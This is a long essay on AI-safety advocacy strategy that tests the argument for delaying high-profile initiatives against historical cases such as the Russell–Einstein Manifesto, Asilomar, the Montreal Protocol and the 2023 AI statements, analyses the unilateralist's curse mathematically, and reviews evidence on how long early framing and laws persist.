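A commenter on the LessWrong post offered what may be a better defence. The model assumes that everybody wants the common good. But many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their disapproval was poor evidence that the leak was a mistake. People in AI safety have more similar aims, so when most of them think a campaign is a bad idea, its organisers have more reason to listen.

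### How to test the case for waiting

A fair backtest has to judge an initiative by what its sponsors knew at the time. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), sets a strict standard for judging scientists' pause on genetic engineering in the 1970s. He wants judges to ignore both the absence of disasters and the benefits that followed. The backtest must then compare what happened with what would have happened if the sponsors had waited, which nobody can observe.

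A critic who lists "initiatives that mattered" leaves out those that faded away and will rarely think of those that never started. The five cases here are all famous, so they have the same bias. The advice attributed to the strong version of the argument in each case is also a reconstruction, because Flynn was writing about AI policy, not these cases.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

By 1955 anyone who read a newspaper knew about the hydrogen bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had described the danger to an estimated seven million BBC listeners in December 1954. The physicist Max Born then suggested a joint statement by Nobel laureates, and Russell drafted one that both communists and anti-communists could sign. It warned that nuclear war might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

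Several eminent scientists refused to sign. In *Taking a Stand*, Nickerson (2013) went through their letters to Russell and found five main reasons. Some said the dangers were already well known, or that scientists and governments would never agree. Others thought a public statement would distract from official studies, discredit their own research, or associate them with communists.

Some of these letters come close to the asymmetric-harm argument. Niels Bohr asked whether the statement might interfere with a United Nations conference that summer, where scientists from many countries would meet for open discussion. The physiologist Edgar Adrian wanted official committees to finish their work on radiation, and wished to remain an impartial adviser. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha would not commit himself until his group had collected its data. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn expected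 the statement to achieve little and thought it would do harm if Soviet propagandists misused it.

The strong version would have supported them. A botched statement could have given scientists who opposed the bomb a lasting reputation as communist dupes, the official studies were under way, and waiting a few months seemed harmless. But the delay would have lost Albert Einstein's signature, because he died within days of signing in April 1955. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Einstein's name certainly increased the manifesto's immediate impact. Russell had feared a "damp squib", but Pugwash's *Audio* (1955) describes intense interest from the world's media at the launch that July.

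The long-term effects are much less clear. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The first, in 1957, attracted only 22 of the 64 people invited, partly because some suspected a political motive. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) reports that Western critics called the participants naive or communist stooges. So some of the feared damage to reputations did occur, though Joseph Rotblat, one of the organisers, thought scientists were no longer suspicious after the Moscow conference of 1960.

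McMaster University credits Pugwash with a crucial role in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Nickerson says only that it helped, and quotes a reviewer who asked in 1969 what part it had played in the treaty and whether its rich sponsor had caused its "political impotence". The meetings were private and unrecorded, and participants' memories disagree, so the question is hard to settle. It is also unclear how much would have been lost without Russell. Born and the chemist Otto Hahn were preparing a very similar statement for non-communist Western scientists only, so the public would have heard the warning anyway, but probably without signatures from both sides.

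The cancer researcher Alexander Haddow, one of the refusers, wrote to Russell the day after the launch wondering whether he had "failed in [his] duty", though he still stood by his decision.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) opened by asking scientists to "assemble in conference to appraise the perils". It was a high-profile action that asked for deliberation. Biologists did something similar in 1974, with far more immediate effect.

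The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned in 1971 to object. In January 1973, about 100 scientists met without journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. That summer, participants at another conference learned that a new technique could join DNA from almost any two sources. After about half an hour's discussion, they voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the danger, and to publish the letter.

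Berg then led a small committee for the Academy. In July 1974 the committee publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance or toxins to harmless bacteria, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Everybody complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, only four or five people voted against it, and the NIH adopted it the next day as interim rules for the laboratories it funded.

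Two premises of the asymmetric-harm argument clearly held. Strict laws might have lasted for years, and a public scare could have hurt all of biology, which depended on public money. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, warned that the debate "could lead to harmful restrictions on all scientific research". The third premise, that waiting would lose little, was much weaker. Berg was getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about the risks.

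The strong version leads to conflicting advice here. It supports stopping the experiments until somebody understands the danger, but also withholding the public letter until somebody knows whether there is any danger. A small committee could hardly have stopped laboratories all over the world without a public appeal, and the pause gave the Asilomar meeting time to work. A rule that always required deliberation before high-profile action would therefore have prevented the deliberation that depended on this appeal. Bostrom and colleagues even cite the moratorium as a good way to lift the unilateralist's curse, because the scientists replaced individual choices with a joint one.

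Abelson's fears then partly came true. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a noisy public hearing and imposed a three-month local moratorium. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Someone running the backtest in 1977 might have concluded that Berg should have kept quiet.

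By 1995 Asilomar looked much better. Congress had passed no restrictive law, the NIH had relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated, and scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Berg and Singer, who had both helped to organise the conference and so were judging their own work, concluded that scientists had benefited from being open and careful. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*, written for the 50th anniversary, argues that scientific self-regulation of this kind eventually led to distrust.

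Most of the harm the asymmetric-harm argument predicts occurred, but it didn't last. It is less certain that the public letter was better than a quieter approach. Without the letter, Congress might have ignored the subject, or an accident might have led to much harsher laws.

### The Montreal Protocol

Critics of caution could cite the Montreal Protocol, the best-known success of environmental diplomacy. In September 1987 two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 but had not proved its cause, and decisive measurements came only as the negotiators were finishing.

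The strong version of the argument probably would not have stopped the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol. CFCs stay in the air for about 50 to 100 years, so each year of delay would add to damage that nobody could quickly undo. The negotiators knew this and had no reason to think that waiting would do little harm. There had also been a great deal of deliberation already, since the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed 13 years earlier how CFCs destroy ozone.

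The result changes if the backtest starts in 1974. Molina and Rowland published their theory that CFCs destroy ozone that June, and by September they were publicly calling for a ban. Their evidence was laboratory chemistry and calculations, as nobody had yet observed an ozone hole. Manufacturers disputed the theory, and a mistake could have discredited atmospheric scientists for years. A supporter of the strong version would probably have told the two chemists to collect more evidence first. Yet they were right, and the public campaign contributed to an American ban on most CFC sprays in 1978.

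The outcome is clearer here than in the other cases. Countries tightened the treaty several times, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The treaty also had a bad side effect, since some of the replacement chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to cut those until 2016. NASA scientists have simulated a world in which nobody regulated CFCs, and about two-thirds of its ozone is gone by 2065. But the simulation compares regulation with no regulation at all, so it can't show how much would have been lost if Molina and Rowland had kept quiet for another three years.

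### The two AI statements of 2023

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

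The organisers knew that AI was improving quickly and that the public had started to pay attention after ChatGPT's release, but they didn't know whether or how governments would respond. First impressions might last, and a failed campaign could make the whole field look hysterical. Flynn had heard plausible arguments in 2017 that drawing wide attention to AI's dangers might be bad. The strong version therefore implies that they shouldn't have published the pause letter. The extinction statement is a harder case because, although it was extremely visible, it called for no particular policy and so resembles the broad aims that Flynn was willing to recommend.

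No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter, so it failed in its stated aim. Timnit Gebru and other critics of the industry complained that it drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from existing harms. But the failure evidently did not discredit the subject, because the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement two months later. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission quoted that statement in a major speech. In November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models.

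This does not prove that the statements caused these policies. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before anyone signed them, and officials might have acted anyway. Some of the gains were also fragile, as when President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025. Any harm from political polarisation could take even longer to appear. The statements are good evidence that a prominent failure need not ruin a field within months, but they are almost no evidence about whether waiting would have been better.

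### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

If "initiatives that mattered" means those with the largest effects, the most important ones in AI safety may be three companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had long thought that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google to develop advanced AI first. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic.

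Early choices persisted in this case. A company takes on investors, staff and competitors, and its founders can't easily close it if they change their minds. OpenAI began as a non-profit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for computing power. The founders argued that waiting would lose a great deal, because somebody less careful would build the technology first. Critics of deliberation now also argue that delay would lose a great deal. Each group that accepted this argument became a competitor, which gave the next group a reason to hurry.

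Under the strong version, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic should have waited until they understood how another laboratory would affect the race. That version might not have applied to DeepMind's founding in 2010, which attracted little public attention and so was hardly high-profile. A rule limited to high-profile actions can exclude little-noticed decisions that have enormous consequences.

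The companies sped up progress and competition, using money and staff that came partly from people worried about safety. But they have also done much of the field's technical research. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed a way to train AI systems from human judgements, which made later models better behaved and much easier to sell.

No one can say with confidence what would have happened without the three companies. Google already had a strong AI group of its own, and its researchers invented the design behind modern language models in 2017. Powerful AI might have arrived a few years later, with fewer competitors and perhaps fewer people inside the companies who cared about safety. Even so, a critic cannot use the founding of these companies to show that caution has absurd results, because the view that the founders should have waited is far from absurd.

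### Two uses of Semmelweis

Both sides of this debate cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who pioneered handwashing in 1847. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists him with Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among people who did great good by acting alone. 80,000 Hours treats his quarrels with colleagues as a warning, and suggests that clearer communication and better relationships might have saved many of the thousands of patients who died over the following decades.

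These accounts are compatible because they judge different decisions. Semmelweis was right to make doctors wash their hands before anybody could explain why it worked. If he had waited about 20 years for germ theory, more patients would have died. He was much less successful at persuading other hospitals to do the same.

The warning is a good argument for learning to explain an idea, but a poor one for delay. Semmelweis was slow to publish, and his book on the discovery came out only in 1861. Until then other people had to describe his discovery, and some readers misunderstood it. An earlier and better account might have done more for his reputation than a longer silence, though nobody knows whether the doctors of the time would have listened even if he had been more polite.

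### Every initiative, or only many?

At its boldest, the critics' charge is that the case for waiting would have ruled out every safety initiative that mattered. The table lists the two ozone decisions and the two AI statements separately because the strong version treats them differently.

| Initiative | Probable advice of the strong version | Would following it have made things worse? |
|---|---|---|
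| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Wait for the official studies | Probably, but perhaps not by much |
| Public call for a DNA moratorium, 1974 | Unclear, since the call was a way to deliberate | Probably, if it had meant silence |
| Call for a CFC ban, 1974 | Wait for more evidence | Very probably |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Go ahead | No |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Wait | Unknown |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Wait, or treat it as an exception | Unknown, but there are signs that it helped |
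| Founding of the three AI companies | Wait, except perhaps for DeepMind | Quite possibly not |

The strong version of the case for deliberating would not have ruled out every past safety initiative, since it would have allowed the Montreal Protocol. The founding of the AI companies is also not a clear example of something that caution would have wrongly prevented.

The strong version would have delayed several well-known initiatives that now look worthwhile, so "many" holds in that sense. The call for a CFC ban is the best example. The evidence was incomplete, an error would have been public and embarrassing, and more research was possible, but delay would still have been a mistake. One such case is enough to refute a rule that admits no exceptions. The strong version is only a default, however, and a default can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. A handful of famous cases can't show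 how often it is wrong. Finding that out would require choosing cases before looking at their results, for instance by taking every open letter that scientists published in a given decade.

The modest version of the argument, which only asks people to weigh the risk of lasting damage, would have done little to hinder these initiatives. Russell spent months exchanging letters with scientists who disagreed, and Berg had been discussing the danger for three years before the public call for a moratorium. The hastiest step in these cases was the half-hour discussion in 1973 that produced the first public letter about recombinant DNA, and that letter asked only for a committee to study the problem.

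## Does the unilateralist's curse justify a ban or only a higher bar?

Famous cases can't show how often bold initiatives go wrong, but a simple model suggests that well-meaning people will start too many. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the 1850s, but almost nobody had before 1859, when Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues give this as an example of the unilateralist's curse. One landowner's misjudgment was enough to cause the damage, however many others had judged the risk correctly.

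*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* reports that people on the forum LessWrong cite the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something risky. The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than a ban.

### How the curse works

Suppose that any one of *N* people could start an initiative alone, and that all of them want what is best for everyone. The initiative's true value, V∗, is negative, so nobody should start it. But each person has only an estimate of that value, V∗ + *d*, where *d* is a random error independent of everyone else's. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*.

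1. A person wrongly thinks the initiative is good if *d* is larger than −V∗. The probability of this is 1 − *F*(−V∗).
2. The probability that a given person correctly holds back is therefore *F*(−V∗).
3. Because the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* people hold back is *F*(−V∗)^*N*.
4. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−V∗)^*N*.

If an initiative has a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), one person acting alone would wrongly start it about 16% of the time. The probability that somebody starts it rises to about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

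Nobody in this example is selfish, and the estimates are right on average. But the most optimistic person decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

The curse is worst for initiatives that are only moderately bad. If the true value is −3, the probability that at least one of four people starts the initiative is about half a percent, because hardly anyone makes a mistake that large. Someone is likely to start a disastrous initiative only if people's errors in judging it are also large.

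### A higher bar

Experienced bidders protect themselves by offering less than an item seems to be worth. Similarly, someone who could start an initiative alone can adopt a rule of doing so only if they estimate its value to be well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is about 0.54 when two people could each act alone and 1 when four could. In a group of four, someone who estimates the value at 0.8 should therefore hold back, while someone who estimates it at 1.2 should go ahead.

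These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The true values of possible initiatives must follow a standard normal distribution, so that good ones are as common as bad ones, and the errors must be standard normal and independent. Everyone must know all this, know how many others could act, and use the same threshold. The numbers illustrate how a threshold works, but people planning a campaign can't use them to decide when to launch it, because they don't know these things.

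The table shows the probability that the initiative goes ahead with four people, calculated from the formula, and includes one person deciding alone for comparison.

| True value | One person decides | Any of four can start it | Any of four can, but only above a threshold of 1 | All four must think it good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
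| +1 | 84% | Over 99.9% | 94% | 50% |
| +2 | 98% | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 91% |

The threshold stops most of the bad initiatives and few of the good ones, while a ban stops them all. In this model, a ban does worse than even ignoring the curse. Averaged over every possible initiative, a ban yields exactly 0, four people who act on their raw estimates gain 0.23, and four who use the threshold gain 0.33. (These averages follow from the assumptions that Bostrom and colleagues make, though they don't report them.)

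That result would change if most initiatives were bad. If their average value were −1 instead of 0, four people acting on raw estimates would lose about 0.18 per initiative, and a ban would be better than letting them act this way. A higher threshold would be better still, because a sufficiently favourable estimate would outweigh the low average. The model would support a ban only if no evidence could ever be strong enough to justify acting.

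### When anyone can block

The same mathematics applies in reverse when one person can stop an initiative. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays dead. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

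If four people each have a veto, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and somebody will wrongly block an initiative with a true value of +1 about 50% of the time. The remedy is also reversed, so each person should object only if the initiative looks clearly bad. If each objected only when their estimate was below −1, the good initiative would go ahead 91% of the time, and one with a true value of −1 would still be blocked 94% of the time.

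In a 2022 post, *EA and the current funding situation*, Will MacAskill, the philosopher who co-wrote the paralysis argument, described this problem among effective altruists and called it the "bureaucrat's curse", crediting Nick Beckstead with the idea. When somebody asks for comments on a plan and one person strongly objects, going ahead feels irresponsible, even if it would be right. MacAskill thought that effective altruists were generally too cautious, and that people had even used worries about unilateralism to argue against competition between organisations.

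This is one insider's impression, and the same post said that the community was managing risks of harm pretty well. The post was largely about how to spend the fortune of FTX's founder, and FTX collapsed later that year. The collapse is a reason to doubt the judgement that the community was already cautious enough, though it doesn't refute what MacAskill said about vetoes.

Economists had compared these two ways of deciding much earlier. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, imagined two managers who screen projects. If either can approve a project, more bad ones get through. If both must approve it, the organisation rejects more good ones. The two rules differ only when the managers disagree, so the better rule depends on whether the disputed projects do more good than harm on average. Requiring both approvals is better when

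*ax*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) < (1 − *a*)*x*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

Here *a* is the share of projects that are good, *x*₁ is the gain from a good project, *x*₂ is the loss from a bad one, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that a manager approves a good project and a bad one, respectively.

For example, suppose that half of all projects are good, and that two managers independently review each project, each approving 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If a good project gains 100 and a bad one loses 100, requiring both approvals is worth an average of 27.5 per project, and requiring only one is worth 22.5. If a good project gains 200 instead, requiring only one approval is better, because it is worth 70.5 per project and requiring both is worth 59.5.

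The size of the possible harm therefore matters a great deal. If the asymmetric-harm argument is right that a bad public move does far more damage than a good one does good, the field should demand more agreement before anyone acts. But that asymmetry has to be shown for the action in question. Writing about firms and economies in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favour a single approval were the more plausible ones.

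### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to lift the curse, each suited to different circumstances.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If five people average their independent estimates, the probability that they wrongly start an initiative with a true value of −1 falls from 58% to about 1%. The model therefore strongly supports deliberation in the ordinary sense. But deliberation isn't always possible or sufficient. People may not know who else is considering the same step, and sharing the information may itself do harm, as with a recipe for a dangerous virus. They may also still disagree after hearing everything.

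When people can't talk to each other, each can correct their own estimate by imagining that they are the most optimistic of everyone who could act, and asking what they would then believe about the initiative. The thresholds rest on this reasoning. The philosophers who propose it concede that the full calculation is usually infeasible, because people are not ideal reasoners and the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number.

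The remaining option is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would lower the probability of a mistake in the example to one person's 16%. A majority vote among five people would lower it to 3%. People can also follow laws and customs that already limit unilateral action. Where none exist, they can create a new way to decide jointly, as biologists did with their 1974 moratorium.

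A vote restricted to those now able to act would be biased towards acting, because it would leave out people who could have learned how but didn't because they thought it was a bad idea. In AI safety, a vote among existing campaign groups would have this bias, since people who doubted the value of campaigning would not have founded such a group. A vote among researchers who had chosen not to campaign could be biased the other way.

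All three remedies let some initiatives go ahead. The group may approve, or the estimate may be high enough even after the correction.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The model's assumption that everyone wants the common good is only roughly true of AI safety, because the field includes both employees of AI companies and campaigners who want to restrict those companies. An employee who calls a bill harmful may be sincere and right, but still has a stake in the outcome, so others should give the objection less weight than it would get in the model.

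Deferring to a group can also do harm if the group's aims are bad. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gave the example of mafia bosses who run a cartel. If each boss defers to the others instead of leaving when it seems best, the cartel lasts longer and everyone else is worse off.

The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful. People in a small field read the same forums and often take their views from the same few thinkers. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave the example of a population in which 90% follow one guru and the other 10% follow many different teachers. Any act the guru dislikes will count as unilateral, even if the other 10% all agree that the guru is wrong.

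There is little direct evidence about AI safety, but researchers have measured shared errors among AI systems. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking whether a program was correct. Errors by models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. If four people's errors were as closely correlated, the probability that one of them wrongly started an initiative with a true value of −1 would fall from 50% to about 35%.

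Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting less useful. Li and Hai show that when errors are correlated, even a majority vote of an infinitely large group will sometimes be wrong. In the same example, at a correlation of 0.6, such a vote would approve the bad initiative about 10% of the time, compared with 16% for one person. So someone who disagrees with nearly everyone in a like-minded field has less reason to hold back than the simple model implies.

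Finally, people in the model have no prior tendency to act too much or too little. If each of four people instead underestimates the value of every initiative by 1, the effect is the same as a threshold of 1, and a good initiative with a true value of +1 goes ahead 94% of the time. If the four also adopt a threshold of 1 to counter the curse, that falls to 50%. Bostrom and colleagues compare correcting only one of two opposite biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

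It is unclear whether AI safety has such a bias. Flynn's report of a wide consensus against premature action suggests it did in 2017, and *EA and the current funding situation* gives a reason it might persist: people criticise organisations for their mistakes but never blame anyone for failing to found one. But Karnofsky thinks people generally overestimate how reliably good their own actions are. Founders in particular may be too optimistic, which would call for a higher threshold.

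The assumption of a bell curve may also be wrong. If a few initiatives are vastly better than the rest, it may be worth tolerating many mistakes to find them. *Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, documents that the investment committees of major venture capital firms let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early-stage investment, but require a majority for later ones. The investors say that this helps them catch outliers. They can tolerate the failures because they can lose only what they invest. A charitable project has no such limit on the harm it can do, as MacAskill also noted. The comparison is therefore less useful if Kokotajlo and Oprea are right that the worst projects are as extreme as the best.

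### Where the curse matters most

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but thought society often has the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch them. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and usually fail, but a market economy benefits from their attempts. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulphates, but is unlikely to do so over the world's objections, because countries usually settle such matters by long negotiation.

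Armstrong thought the curse mattered most where these protections are missing, and named tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. Tail risks are small chances of extreme harm, such as an engineered flu virus escaping from a laboratory. With little data about them, people rely on theoretical models that give very different answers, and larger errors make the curse worse. Leaded petrol was under-regulated because governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to catch pollution. New technologies may have no rules at all, and a large company can spread a new technology to so many users that regulators find it hard to withdraw.

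Armstrong listed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as all three at once. But his argument was mainly about people who build and release technology, and it counts more clearly against launching a dangerous AI system than against publishing an open letter about one. Even for technology companies, he advised against relying on a naive first judgement, and added that this didn't mean they should never go ahead.

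*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to AI developers who each believe that their rivals would be less careful. Each developer then hurries to be first, believing that this is best for everyone, and the race becomes more dangerous. The original model fits this case only loosely, because it assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever starts it, while these developers think that it matters greatly who gets there first.

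*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that treating the curse as a general reason to conform would slow progress everywhere, even though acting alone does more good than harm in most areas. It adds that people already understand the danger where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology. Anyone who wants to stop an initiative should therefore describe the specific harm it would do, rather than appeal to a vague rule that reinforces people's natural deference.

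This complaint is fair when the appeal to the curse is vague. Someone who says only "beware of the unilateralist's curse" has not said how many people could act, whether they have thought about it, or how wrong they are likely to be, and the model can't be applied without these details. But the demand for specific harms goes too far if it means ignoring other people's judgement. When nine well-informed colleagues have studied a plan and rejected it, their verdict is evidence, even if they can't all explain it well. One commenter suggested a sensible compromise, "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". People would form their own views, so that agreement between them is useful evidence, and then use everyone's views to make important decisions.

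### What the curse adds to the case for waiting

The unilateralist's curse is a reason for care separate from the asymmetric-harm argument, and it applies even when possible gains and losses are the same size. It makes harmful initiatives more common but doesn't make each one worse. Supporters of deliberation can therefore appeal to it without proving that early errors last, though it can't serve as proof that they do.

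The curse is also a better argument for consultation than for delay. A campaigner who waits a year without learning anything or consulting anyone is just as likely to be wrong as before. Research helps if it makes estimates more accurate. If it halved the errors of four people, the probability that one of them wrongly started an initiative with a true value of −1 would fall from 50% to 9%. Raising the threshold to 1 would have the same effect on that initiative immediately, but it would also stop 6% of initiatives with a true value of +1. Whether it would be better to wait for the research depends on what would be lost by the delay, which the model doesn't include.

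The curse also doesn't apply equally to all high-profile actions. One organisation can publish a report or start a campaign by itself, but it can't pass a law. Legislators have to vote on a bill, and that vote is already a kind of majority decision, although an embarrassing bill could damage the field's reputation before anyone votes on it. If any respected person can stop a campaign by objecting, the group already has the opposite problem, so the curse is a reason to make objections less decisive.

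The answer depends largely on why nobody else has acted. In the model, everyone has considered the initiative, so each person who holds back has judged it to be bad. In practice, most people who have never launched a particular campaign have never thought about it. If ten informed people have considered the campaign and decided against it, an eleventh who likes the idea should find out why and go ahead only with unusually good evidence. If nobody else has considered it, their inaction is hardly evidence against it.

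## What is lost when cautious people leave the framing and the institutions to others?

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, an initiative that nobody starts has a value of zero. In a September 2017 comment on Flynn's post, klevanoff argued that the real value of holding back is often negative. The reason, which could be called the *ceding argument*, is that people who wait hand the subject to others who are less careful.

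klevanoff agreed with most of Flynn's post, including the premise that early mistakes are hard to correct, but used that premise against waiting. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody will ever be close to certain about AI policy, because its problems are so tangled. At some point more research isn't worth what it costs.
2. Other actors carry on in the meantime. Most of them care less about rigour and human welfare, and they get the policies they want.
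3. If early policies are hard to reverse, so are theirs. Doing nothing can therefore turn out worse than making a mistake.
4. Influence builds on itself. Policymaking runs on informal networks, so people who gain standing early tend to have more of it later.
5. Early movers frame the subject. klevanoff thought it much better for policymakers to meet AI first as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage.
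6. Waiting does not lead to an absence of policy, then, but to "less considered policy".

As evidence that others were already acting, klevanoff pointed to China's new national AI strategy, a new AI programme at a Washington think tank, and the attention that Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI had attracted that month. The commenter added that a public proposal gets other people working on an idea, and that it is better to make reversible mistakes early, while they are small, but said this was not a call for immediate action.

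Most of this concerns *C* in the act-or-wait model, the damage that others do in the meantime, and not *k*, the share of the benefit that survives a late launch. klevanoff was right that AI would not stay neglected. But the comment only asserted that early advantages last, and the evidence for that differs between the two things a cautious group might lose. One is the framing, meaning how people first understand an issue. The other is the institutions, meaning the laws and the bodies that make decisions, along with the people who design and staff them. (Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an American advocacy group, has since made a longer case for advocacy over research.)

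### How long does an early frame last?

People who first hear AI described as a consumer product, a weapon, a threat to jobs or a danger to human survival may judge later proposals by that description. In experiments, though, most such effects fade quickly.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing arguments about the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, and about a plan to limit urban growth. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people gave more weight to the one they heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. The exceptions were people who thought carefully about each argument as it arrived. Their opinions were more stable, and the earlier argument influenced them more.

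A field experiment in Texas had a similar result. During the 2006 election for governor, Alan Gerber and three colleagues arranged for the incumbent's campaign to randomise when and how heavily its television advertisements ran in different parts of the state. The campaign spent about $2 million, and the researchers had interviewers call about 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements had strong but short-lived effects on voting intentions.

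So a group probably doesn't gain much from being the first to describe AI to the general public, unless it keeps repeating its message. Lawmakers and officials may be more like Chong and Druckman's careful minority, which would make klevanoff's advice to reach them early sounder. Neither experiment tested whether they are, and neither tracked people's impressions for years.

Historical cases cover longer periods, but they make it much harder to rule out other causes. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced how Americans thought about nuclear power. In the 1950s, press coverage was enthusiastic, and one federal commission and one congressional committee, both friendly to the industry, controlled policy. Coverage turned critical well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and opponents took their case to courts, states and other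 committees. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the committee in 1977.

The early frame for nuclear power lasted about two decades, probably because institutions kept it up. By the time it collapsed, utilities had ordered nearly all the reactors that the country has run since. If the most important decisions about AI come within a few years, as many people in the field expect, a frame has to last only until then to influence them.

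### How long do laws and agencies last?

Laws are much more persistent than advertisements. In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff collected the histories of more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. The method, a regression discontinuity design, compares measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. Whether such a measure passed is close to random, so any later difference between the two groups is probably an effect of passing.

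Passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. That difference would have disappeared if losing campaigns had tried again and won. Congressional legislation, state legislation and referendums abroad showed similar persistence.

This is the best evidence available for klevanoff's third step, but it supports Flynn's premise just as well. Suppose a cautious group stays out while a rival's flawed bill has an even chance of passing. If passing the bill would raise the chance of a flawed law in 20 years by 40 points, an even chance of passing raises it by about 20. If the group instead rushes out a flawed bill with the same chance of passing, the risk rises by the same amount. The persistence of law makes both errors worse, so it isn't enough on its own to decide which to risk.

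Two details in the same research make delay look less harmful for AI. Measures that attracted a lot of news coverage, or affected many people directly, tended to persist less. And where a policy had more than 55% support, the effect of passing it was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because popular policies are more likely to pass eventually anyway. Defeats are also less final than victories, so a popular AI law that fails this year may well return. In local referendums on land conservation, towns where a measure barely failed went on to pass about 0.28 more such measures than towns where one barely passed.

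Agencies are harder to study than laws, because an agency can lose its purpose but keep its name, or keep its purpose under a new name. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that of 175 American federal agencies at work in 1923, 148 still existed 50 years later. But comparing two dates misses every agency created and closed in between. David Lewis counted all the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that about 60% had already closed, and that a change of political control made closure more likely. An agency founded by one party is therefore a less secure gain than a law.

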